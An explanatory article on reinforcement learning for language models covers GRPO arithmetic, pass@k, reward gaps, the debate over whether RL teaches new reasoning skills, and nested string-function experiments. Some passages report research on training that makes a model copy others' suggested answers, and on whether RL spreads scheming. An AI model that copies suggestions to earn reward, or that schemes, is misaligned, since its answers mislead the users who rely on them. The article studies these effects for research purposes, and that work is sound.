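# Incentive design in reinforcement learning for language models: when a reward teaches a new skill and when it does not

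## How a reward changes a model, and three ways the push towards a skill disappears

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of training methods in which a system acts, something scores the result, and training makes the better-scoring actions more likely. These methods are older than language models. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) follows them from dynamic programming and small lookup tables, through programs that learned Atari games, to recent "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer. RL is now a standard stage in building such models, and the training runs can be very large. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that produced more than 100 million attempts at training tasks over four weeks.

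Developers use RL because it raises scores, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to tell whether a higher score means a new skill. RL strengthens whatever earned more reward than the alternatives the model tried, so the result depends heavily on which problems are in the training set and exactly what earns the reward. Most of the ways this can go wrong follow from fairly simple arithmetic.

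### From a base model to a scored attempt

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The same question can therefore get different answers, and every possible answer has some probability. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

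The base model is the model before the RL under study. It may have been through only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, or also through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it to imitate chosen example texts. An attempt is one complete answer from the model, including its working. Researchers also call this a rollout, completion or trajectory.

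Each attempt then gets a score. A verifiable reward is a score computed by an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running unit tests. The score is usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final result, so an attempt that reaches the right number by luck scores the same as one that derives it. A process reward also depends on whether the intermediate steps are correct, which is often much harder to check than the answer.

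The policy-gradient update uses the scores to change the model's parameters ("policy" is the RL word for how the model assigns probabilities to its possible actions). For each attempt, calculus gives the direction to move the parameters to make that attempt more likely. The update multiplies each direction by a number that reflects the attempt's score, adds up the results, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the sum. A positive number makes the attempt more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely.

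Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a simpler alternative to policy-gradient training. The model produces attempts, and the developer discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. The wrong attempts have no direct effect on the model, whereas a policy-gradient update can make them less likely.

### GRPO with eight attempts at one problem

Where does the multiplying number come from? In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, it comes from comparing attempts at the same problem. The model makes a group of attempts, say eight. The number for each attempt, its advantage, is

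advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages always add up to zero. GRPO raises the probability of the two correct attempts, lowers that of the six wrong ones, and moves on to the next batch of problems with the slightly changed model. Under an outcome reward, every token in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73, including tokens in unnecessary or mistaken steps.

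A rarer success gets a larger push. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is about +2.65, and the advantage of each wrong attempt is about −0.38.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, so all eight advantages are 0. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The advantages are also 0 when all eight attempts are right, because every reward again equals the mean. Such a set of attempts is a zero-advantage group, and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce these groups.

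Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an alternative to GRPO, trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each attempt with that prediction. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods over more than 1,200 training runs. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts. GRPO caught up as the batches grew, but it needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. A critic therefore makes better use of few attempts, but if every attempt at a problem scores 0 and the critic has learned to predict 0, PPO, like GRPO, has nothing to reinforce.

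### Why pass@k differs from accuracy

Accuracy is the share of single attempts that succeed. Researchers who want to know what a model can do at all, given many tries, use pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. For a single problem on which each independent attempt has a chance q of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q = 0.01, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is 0.99^256, or about 0.08, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%. At k = 256, a problem that the model gets wrong 99 times in 100 therefore counts as one it nearly always solves.

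The two measures can move in opposite directions, so accuracy alone can hide a loss in pass@256. A model with a 10% chance of solving each of a hundred problems has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@256 of practically 100%. If training then makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, its pass@1 rises to 60% and its pass@256 falls to 60%.

Pass@k therefore helps show whether training has taught a new skill. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, the most likely explanation is sharpening, meaning that training has made solutions the base model could already produce more likely and has added no new ones. If the trained model can solve within 256 attempts problems that the base model failed in all 256, training has probably added something. Cai and colleagues use pass@256 in this way, as a stand-in for the limit of what a model can reason out, but it is a rough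 one. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts on average will usually look unsolvable at k = 256. And if there are a thousand possible answers, blind guessing would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

A problem can count as solvable under pass@k and still rarely give GRPO anything to learn from. In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model has about a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. But in a group of eight, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.99^8, also about 92%, and GRPO gets no update from those groups.

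Cai and colleagues sort training problems along this scale. They let a model attempt each problem up to 256 times, repeat that with three random seeds, and average the position of the first correct answer. Problems solved at the first attempt are Easy, those solved by the 8th are Medium, by the 32nd Hard, and by the 256th Frontier, and the rest are Beyond. Frontier problems are what other researchers call the edge of competence, where a model usually fails but sometimes succeeds. Even these problems give little training signal, because at a success chance of 1 in 256, only about 3% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct one.

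### The reward gap

The arithmetic so far has concerned whole answers, but many different answers can share a skill. For example, in some attempts at a problem, a model checks its solution by substituting it back into the equation. Let p be the share of attempts that include this check. How does RL change p?

It helps to set the neural network aside and treat the model as a plain list of possible outputs, each with its own probability. Assume that training changes each probability in proportion to the output's reward minus the average reward:

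rate of change of P(output) = P(output) × (reward of output − average reward)

Add this up over all the outputs that use the skill. On the left stands the rate of change of p. On the right stands p × (A − average reward), where A is the mean reward of attempts with the skill. Write B for the mean reward of attempts without it. The overall average is pA + (1 − p)B, and subtracting that from A leaves (1 − p)(A − B). Hence

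rate of change of p = p(1 − p) × (A − B)

The difference A − B is the reward gap. In this idealised model, the reward's effect on the skill depends only on this gap and the current share p.

Suppose the model checks its answer in one attempt out of ten, so p = 0.1 and p(1 − p) = 0.09. On an easy equation, it is right 95% of the time without the check and 97% of the time with it. A second problem has a false root that only the check exposes. Attempts without the check always fail, and attempts with the check succeed half the time because the model still makes algebra mistakes. A third problem needs mathematics that the model cannot do.

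| Problem | Reward with the skill | Reward without it | Reward gap | Rate of change of p at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| Needs the skill | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The push towards checking is 25 times as strong on the problem that needs it as on the easy one. If the gaps stayed constant, p would take about 9 units of training time to rise from 10% to 90% on the problem that needs checking, and about 220 on the easy one. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the idealised model leaves out, but here that only lowers the ratio from 25 to about 24.5.

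The formula gives three ways for the push to disappear.

If the model never tries the skill, p is zero and so is the product, however large the gap would have been. A language model gives every text some tiny probability, so p is never exactly zero, but training sees only a finite number of attempts. If one attempt in a billion used the skill, even 100 million attempts, the scale of Reflection's run, would most likely contain none. RFT doesn't help, because it has no successful attempt to imitate. SFT can help, because the example texts can come from somewhere else. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, had a teacher model write worked solutions, trained on those with SFT, and then ran GRPO on problems chosen by difficulty. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, while plain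 RL with verifiable rewards left it 0.5 points below. The method changes both the examples and the choice of problems, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. The result is consistent with the idea that RL had too few successes to reinforce.

The push towards a skill can also disappear when the model tries the skill but does not need it. On the easy equation, p is high enough, but attempts without the check already earn 0.95, so a skill can add at most 0.05. Adding more easy problems of the same kind doesn't widen the gap between attempts with and without the check. The gap can even be negative if the model checks badly at first and changes right answers to wrong ones. It might then score 0.90 with the check and 0.95 without, and RL would remove the habit before the model had become good at it.

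A problem can also be impossible for the model, meaning that the skill alone is not enough to earn reward. The model may check perfectly and still score 0 because something else is missing, and an outcome reward gives no credit for partial progress. Even on these problems, a process reward that gave 0.2 for every correctly performed check would create a gap of 0.2 between attempts with one such check and attempts with none, but it would also reward pointless checks.

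The cleanest test of this reasoning uses nested string functions, small text puzzles that can require one step or several in combination.

### The same relation in evolutionary biology

The formula is a special case of something more general. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, consider any trait to which one can give a score, from flattery to the activity of some feature inside the network, and ask how its average level changes in one training step. Let ω be the factor by which the step multiplies the probability of a given output, and let s be that output's trait score. Then

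change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω × change in s)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a trait from one generation to the next. The second term vanishes for a trait that one can read off the text, because a given text has the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. If s is 1 for attempts that use a skill and 0 for the others, and ω rises in step with reward as in the idealised model, the covariance works out as p(1 − p) times the reward gap, multiplied by the step size.

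Soubki and colleagues first checked this on a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action and not on the trait, but they could vary how often the trait accompanied high quality. With the same reward function throughout, the trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and less common when it tended to accompany low quality. When no action showed the trait, its level could not change, which is a small example of the never-tried case.

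Their test on a real language model is closer to the not-needed case. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a GRPO-style method on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Between runs, they varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. Each run made 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. They then measured how much wrong suggestions changed the model's answers on 512 fixed questions. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one.

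A model whose own arithmetic is right less often than the suggestion gets more reward by copying the suggestion. Copying therefore has a positive reward gap and competes with doing the arithmetic, even though nobody had rewarded agreement itself.

In these runs, the change calculated from the Price equation closely matched the change the researchers measured separately. This supports the measurements but is limited evidence that the equation can predict changes. The equation is true by definition, and the researchers computed ω by comparing the model before and after each update, so it describes a change that has already happened. Predicting a change from rewards alone also requires the assumption that probabilities follow rewards, which is where the idealised model can fail.

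### What the idealised model leaves out

The largest omission in treating a model as a list of outputs is that a real neural network uses the same parameters for every problem. An update from an algebra problem can therefore change how the model writes code, whereas in the list each probability changes separately and training on one problem doesn't affect the others.

OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its researchers mixed a small amount of data rewarding beneficial traits into a broader RL run. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and it also improved on dozens of separate evaluations, on topics such as deception and health. The improvement carried over to seemingly unrelated behaviours even when the researchers restricted the training to a single domain. Under the list model, performance on those other tasks would not have changed at all. But these traits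 are broad dispositions, and a skill like factoring polynomials may well spread less easily.

When the same parameters govern a skill on every problem, the mix of training problems can strengthen or suppress it. Suppose a model checks its answers at the same rate p on every problem. Then p responds to the average gap over the training set. If nine in ten problems are easy, with a gap of 0.02, and one in ten needs the check, with a gap of 0.5, the average gap is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. This is more than three times the gap on the easy problems alone, and the model would come to check its work on those problems too. Similarly, if using a skill lowers the reward on most of the training set, training can suppress the skill on the few problems that need it.

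The formula also treats A and B as fixed, but a model can get better at a skill as well as use it more often. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of RL for reasoning, separates these two effects. It finds that RL selects among strategies the model saw in its pretraining data, and can route different problems to different strategies. RL also improves how well the model carries out a strategy, though this sometimes contributes less to the gain than selection does. Selection changes p, while improvement changes A and therefore the gap between A and B. This means a skill with hardly any advantage at the start of a run may have a large one later, if it survives until then.

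The formula gives an average over infinitely many attempts, but a real update uses only a handful per problem, so chance also matters. At p = 0.1, about 43% of groups of eight attempts contain none that use the skill.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

In December 2026, a group from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies misaligned behaviour in AI systems, proposed a way to measure such pressures in actual training runs, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that breaks down the change in how often a model shows a trait during RL into the training pressures behind it and quantifies them. The group tested the framework on several RL pipelines and models.

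Apollo Research's motive is safety. Researchers have argued for years, mostly without measurements, about whether RL will make traits such as scheming more common, and Apollo wants measurements that could settle some of those arguments. If developers knew which pressure was spreading an unwanted trait, they could change that part of the training instead of patching the behaviour afterwards. The same question applies when a model doesn't learn a skill that developers want. The fix depends on whether the model never tries the skill or tries it and doesn't need it, and developers can't tell which from the final score alone.

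## Mathematics and coding models that became more accurate without solving more problems

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared RL-trained models with their base models and found that, with enough attempts, the base models solved more problems. Early that year, many researchers believed that RL with verifiable rewards let language models discover new ways of reasoning, as earlier RL systems had discovered new strategies in Go. The paper was a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS, and much of the later work on what RL adds responds to it.

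### The base models catch up

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion. Another group had already trained a version of each with GRPO on the GSM8K and MATH problem collections, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave the original and trained versions the same prompts, without worked examples, on six sets of test problems. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most sets and 1,024 on some small or hard ones, such as the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American competition for school students.

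With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models were ahead. But the base models' pass@k curves rose faster, and the curves crossed at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two other RL-trained models with strong AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models and still ended up behind. The pattern was the same in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

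Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained version mostly solved the same problems. On AIME, the original model found the right answer to 23 of the 30 questions at least once. The RL-trained version did so for 19, all of which the original had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves so that they could watch the change as it happened. They used GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and kept 821 others for testing.

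| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the accuracy gain on the test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and test pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had gone through the same 2,000 problems almost 29 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems.

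Changing the algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues tried six, including PPO and GRPO, and after each one the model's pass@1 on the test problems was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped a little at large k, but the base model still solved more problems. They also raised the RL-trained model's temperature, which controls how randomly it draws tokens, until its output was as varied as the base model's. It still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap.

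### Lucky answers and sound reasoning

A base model that gets 1,024 tries at a question with a whole-number answer will sometimes be right by accident. To see how often, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed the questions that a model could guess without any reasoning, the base model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 problems and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6.

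These are small samples, and solutions are hard to check by hand. One of the two AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. It gives the sum of 195, 367, 562 and 900 as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and the sum of 437 and 468 as 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so the final answer, 73, is correct.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models score well at large k because they sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. There were too many solutions to read, so they had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts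 by hand. They compared the RL-trained DAPO-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, but the RL-trained model stayed ahead under CoT-Pass@K at every K they tested, up to 1,024.

They also offer a theorem to explain why rewarding only the answer should improve the reasoning. It amounts to the reward gap applied to sound reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to a right answer more often than unsound reasoning, training makes it more common. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning and are right 90% of the time, while the rest are right 30% of the time. In a large group, a sound attempt then gets a GRPO advantage of about +0.97 on average, and an unsound one gets about −0.24.

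The theorem explains how RL can make sound solutions more frequent, which is compatible with sharpening. The experiment is stronger evidence against Yue and colleagues than the theorem, because a lead at K = 1,024 means that the trained model soundly solves some problems that the base model did not soundly solve in 1,024 attempts. The experiment's result depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge correctly assessing a larger model's work. Guessing can't fully explain the crossing curves, because they also cross in programming, where passing a full set of unit tests by luck is almost impossible.

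Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to argue that the base model already contained the RL-trained model's solutions. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. A value of 1.25 means that the model gave each token a typical probability of 0.8. They had the RL-trained model write 16 answers to each of two AIME problems and computed the perplexity of these answers under the base model. It was low, in the range of the answers that the base model was most likely to write.

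Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity may also barely change when a few decisive tokens are very unlikely. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains ten decisive ones, and the base model gives each a probability of 1 in 100. Those ten raise the perplexity by less than 5% compared with an answer where the base model is certain of them. But they make the whole answer 100^10 times less likely, so the base model would in practice never write it.

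### Bounded by the base model, or no reason to learn

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL, as currently practised, stays within the limits of the base model. They argue that there are so many possible texts that RL can find correct answers only because pretraining has already made sensible texts likely. When the model produces text that pretraining made unlikely, that text is nearly always nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes the model back towards what it already did.

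Distillation, which means SFT on answers written by a stronger model, doesn't have this problem because the examples come from outside the model. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled version clearly outperformed the base model at every k, so a model of this size could evidently learn more than RL had brought out.

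The other reading is that these experiments gave the models no incentive to learn new skills. In the Omni-MATH run, the base model could already solve 67% of the training problems within 256 attempts. GRPO can raise the reward on those problems without teaching a new skill, by making the existing solutions more frequent. The base model never solved the remaining third, about 650 problems, in 256 attempts, so the groups of eight attempts used in training would hardly ever contain a correct answer to reward. The results would therefore look much the same whether or not RL could teach the model new skills.

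The nested string function tasks were designed with this objection in mind. Later work with small models built for the purpose attributes much of the disagreement to how hard the training problems are.

The scale of the training matters too. The 450 steps, each with eight attempts at each of 128 problems, come to about 460,000 attempts, less than 1/200 of the number in Reflection's run. Most of the evidence on both sides of this debate comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers outside the large companies can download both the base model and the trained one. How far the results apply to the largest models is an open question.

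### Longer training on more varied problems

Liu and colleagues replied in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They suspected that earlier runs had been too short, and too focused on a single subject, for real exploration to begin. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and trained it for much longer, on mathematics and other kinds of task. Long runs tend to stall as a model's answers become uniform, so they added several measures to counter this. One, dynamic sampling, replaces zero-advantage groups with problems on which the model's answers earn different rewards. Another is a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which they updated periodically so that the model could keep changing. They reported that the trained model could solve problems its base model could not.

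Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a group that includes four of ProRL's own authors, later checked this question by question. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts on most tests and recorded which questions it solved at least once. For the second version of ProRL the counts were:

| | Solved by both | Only by ProRL | Only by the base model | By neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
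| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

In total, ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175. Wu and colleagues also found more losses than gains in every other model they examined, although both numbers were small in the models with 14 billion parameters.

The ratio of 48 to 175 makes ProRL look worse than it is, because the base model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, which left only 841 to gain. ProRL solved 5.7% of those 841 and lost 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved. In mathematics alone, it solved 6.6% of what the base model had missed and lost 4.4% of what the base model had solved. On these figures, longer training did make some new problems solvable, but the model also lost some that the base model could solve.

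Results varied widely by task. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, where neighbouring points must have different colours, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%. The base model also solved all of these puzzles when given 2,048 attempts, so the improvement needed no new solutions. On a version with 20 points, ProRL was still ahead of the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30%, compared with 40%.

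Wu and colleagues also compared RL with SFT on the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same collection of problems. On Minerva, the RL-trained model was more accurate in one attempt (41% against 36%), but the SFT model solved more problems within 256 attempts (67% against 55%).

Part of the accuracy gain from RL comes from finishing answers within the token limit, beyond which they score zero, rather than from better reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) split the accuracy gains of 20 published RL-trained models, including the second ProRL, into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from answering before the limit, and "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished. "Reach" is the gain from solving problems that the base model had finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the problems where the two models' results were reversed. Reach never added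 more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For ProRL on physics, at the token limit used in its training, finishing accounted for the whole gain.

Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model of a pair had solved. After resampling the models or reading the solutions, Yang confirmed only 3.5% of these cases. Eight attempts are few for calling a problem unsolved, which would tend to overstate RL's gains, so finding such small gains is stronger evidence that RL added little. But all 20 base models had already learned to write long reasoning, mostly from stronger models, and RL may add more to a model that hasn't.

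### Rewards that carried no information

Higher accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned a new skill, and it may not even show that the reward taught the model anything. Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that this raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models, from other developers, improved little under the random rewards or got worse.

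In the idealised model of RL, coin-toss rewards can't make a model more accurate. The average reward is the same with a skill as without it, so every reward gap is zero. Individual updates still change the model, because each group of eight attempts will contain some lucky and some unlucky ones, but these changes should cancel out over many groups.

Shao and colleagues argue that the upward and downward pushes from random rewards don't quite cancel because of clipping. PPO and GRPO stop pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20%, within one round of updates. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08. Both can reach the lower limit. Random rewards therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math tends to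 work through problems in the style of program code, which happens to work well for it, and training strengthened that habit.

Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that random or wrong rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

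A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that the model's initial strength matters instead. This group also reports gains outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which also studies clipping under random rewards, argues that its training problems were not in Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining data, although it accepts that some test sets may have been. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the improvement under random rewards as an indicator of what a model could already do. If a model can already do something useful with a prompt, some random updates will make that behaviour easier to bring out.

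These experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and they haven't settled which explanation is right. Contamination would explain especially well why the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release. Whatever the cause, a researcher who saw only the 21-point rise on MATH-500 would naturally but wrongly have credited the reward. Researchers can guard against this mistake by running the same training with random rewards, using more than one family of models and problems newer than the models.

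### Which errors disappear

In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) sorts a model's errors by what it would take to fix them and measures how GRPO affects each kind.

| Kind of error | Change under GRPO |
|---|---|
| Goes away at a lower temperature | Shrinks |
| Goes away if the model answers many times and takes the most common answer | Shrinks |
| The right answer turns up, but a wrong one is more common | Grows |
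| The right answer never turns up | Unchanged |

Almost all of the improvement is in the first two rows, where the model already favoured the right answer and only had to give it more consistently. The harm occurs in the third row. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, GRPO tends to make that wrong answer more common.

Fan traces this to the objective itself. Let q(a) be the share of attempts that end in answer a. Then

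pass@1 = ½ × Brier score + ½ × Σ q(a)²

The Brier score is a standard grade for probability forecasts. Here it equals twice the share of right answers minus Σ q(a)², which measures how concentrated the answers are, right or wrong. If a second wrong answer makes up the last 20% in the example, Σ q(a)² is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.38 and the Brier score is 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22. The 30% accuracy is half of 0.22 plus half of 0.38, so half of the objective rewards giving the same answer every time. Fan's alternative starts by treating the spread of answers as a forecast of which one is correct.

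On a single problem, the two halves together push the model towards the right answer, and a wrong majority answer could not become more likely. The damage probably comes from sharing parameters between problems. On most problems that a model can learn from, settling on its most likely answer increases reward, and this tendency carries over to problems where that answer is wrong.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a similar trade-off mathematically (RLVR stands for RL with verifiable rewards). Suppose a model has one strategy that solves every algebra problem and another that solves every geometry problem, and it picks between them at random, regardless of the question. If 80% of the problems are algebra, its pass@1 is 50%. Training it to choose the algebra strategy 90% of the time raises pass@1 to 74%. But the model then solves a geometry problem in only one attempt out of ten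 instead of one in two, and pass@16 falls from nearly 100% to about 96%.

A model that learned to recognise geometry problems would avoid the loss, and *Select and Improve* found that RL can teach this sort of routing. Narrowing also does not always happen. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model trained on GSM8K improved from 58.0% to 61.3% at pass@1 and from 94.5% to 96.9% at pass@256.

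### Borrowing one token in 25

All of these studies compare finished answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, instead changed the base model's choices as it wrote. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to reproduce that gain using the trained model as little as possible or not at all.

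They first tried sharpening alone, using power sampling, which strongly favours answers that already have a high probability under the base model. This recovered roughly a fifth of RL's gain on the easier MATH-500 but brought no consistent improvement on AIME, so sharpening alone was not enough on hard problems.

Next they ran the two models side by side and compared each model's most likely token at every position. Where the models agreed, they sampled the next token from the base model as usual, and where the models disagreed, they used the RL-trained model's choice. The models disagreed at only about 4% of positions, but these substitutions raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. *Sparse but Critical*, an earlier study, had also found that RL changes only a small fraction of token choices.

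Some of these choices are trivial. The RL-trained model begins its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with this word raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain. It is hard to call this a new mathematical skill. The later choices contributed more and were harder to imitate. When Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" and used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models' choices differed, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

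The RL-trained model also writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model, often just before it checks something. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule that inserted "Wait" at positions where the trained model tended to use it, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. The word helps when there is something to check, but a fixed rule also interrupts good reasoning. In successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, few of the replacements were pause or opening words, and about three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

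The experiment is also relevant to the crossing curves. At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the RL-trained model 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, a lead that is statistically significant over the RL-trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. The RL-trained model had evidently learned choices that help on hard problems, even though training hadn't raised its own pass@256, and the base model's greater variety made those choices useful on more problems. The combination has to run both models for every token, so it needs more compute than either model alone. The result also doesn't prove that the base model could never have made the same choices.

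## Nested string functions: training on single steps against training on combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that the training problems behind Yue and colleagues' findings did little to reward learning a new skill. To test this, they used small functions that change a string of letters, which let them control what the model knew at the start and whether the training problems required more than that.

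Each of the 25 functions makes one simple change to a string, such as removing the vowels or doubling every character. They have names like func_16, so the model can't guess from a name what the function does. Predicting the output of one function is the atomic skill. The composed task nests several functions, so the output of one becomes the input of the next.

In the first stage of training, the model learns what each function does. Yuan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model, 50,000 single-function problems with the function's code in the prompt, and collected ten answers to each. They dropped the problems that the model always got right, along with all the wrong answers, which left about 116,000 examples. They then trained the model on these examples as in RFT, but with the code removed from the prompts. The prompts now identify each function only by a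 name such as func_16, so the model has to memorise what the function does. The resulting model is the base model for everything that follows.

In the second stage, the model gets a problem such as func_2(func_16(x)) and an input string, without the functions' code. It earns a reward of 1 if its final string is exactly right and 0 otherwise. Training uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 attempts at each problem, and discards zero-advantage groups. Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two sets, one for training and one for testing. The test problems therefore use functions that the model has already learned but has not been trained to combine. They wrote 256 test problems for each number of functions from one to eight.

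The split may be slightly less strict than it looks, because the 25 functions include three pairs of duplicates with different names, and the two functions in a pair could fall on opposite sides of the split. In one pair, for example, both functions repeat a string n times.

### A three-function problem worked by hand

In func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek"))), the innermost function, func_2, comes first. It removes vowels, which turns "htoek" into "htk". Next, func_14 doubles every character and gives "hhttkk". Finally, func_10 alternates between lower and upper case, so the answer is "hHtTkK". Applying the same functions from the outside in would give "hhTTkk", so getting the right answer requires knowing the order as well as what each function does.

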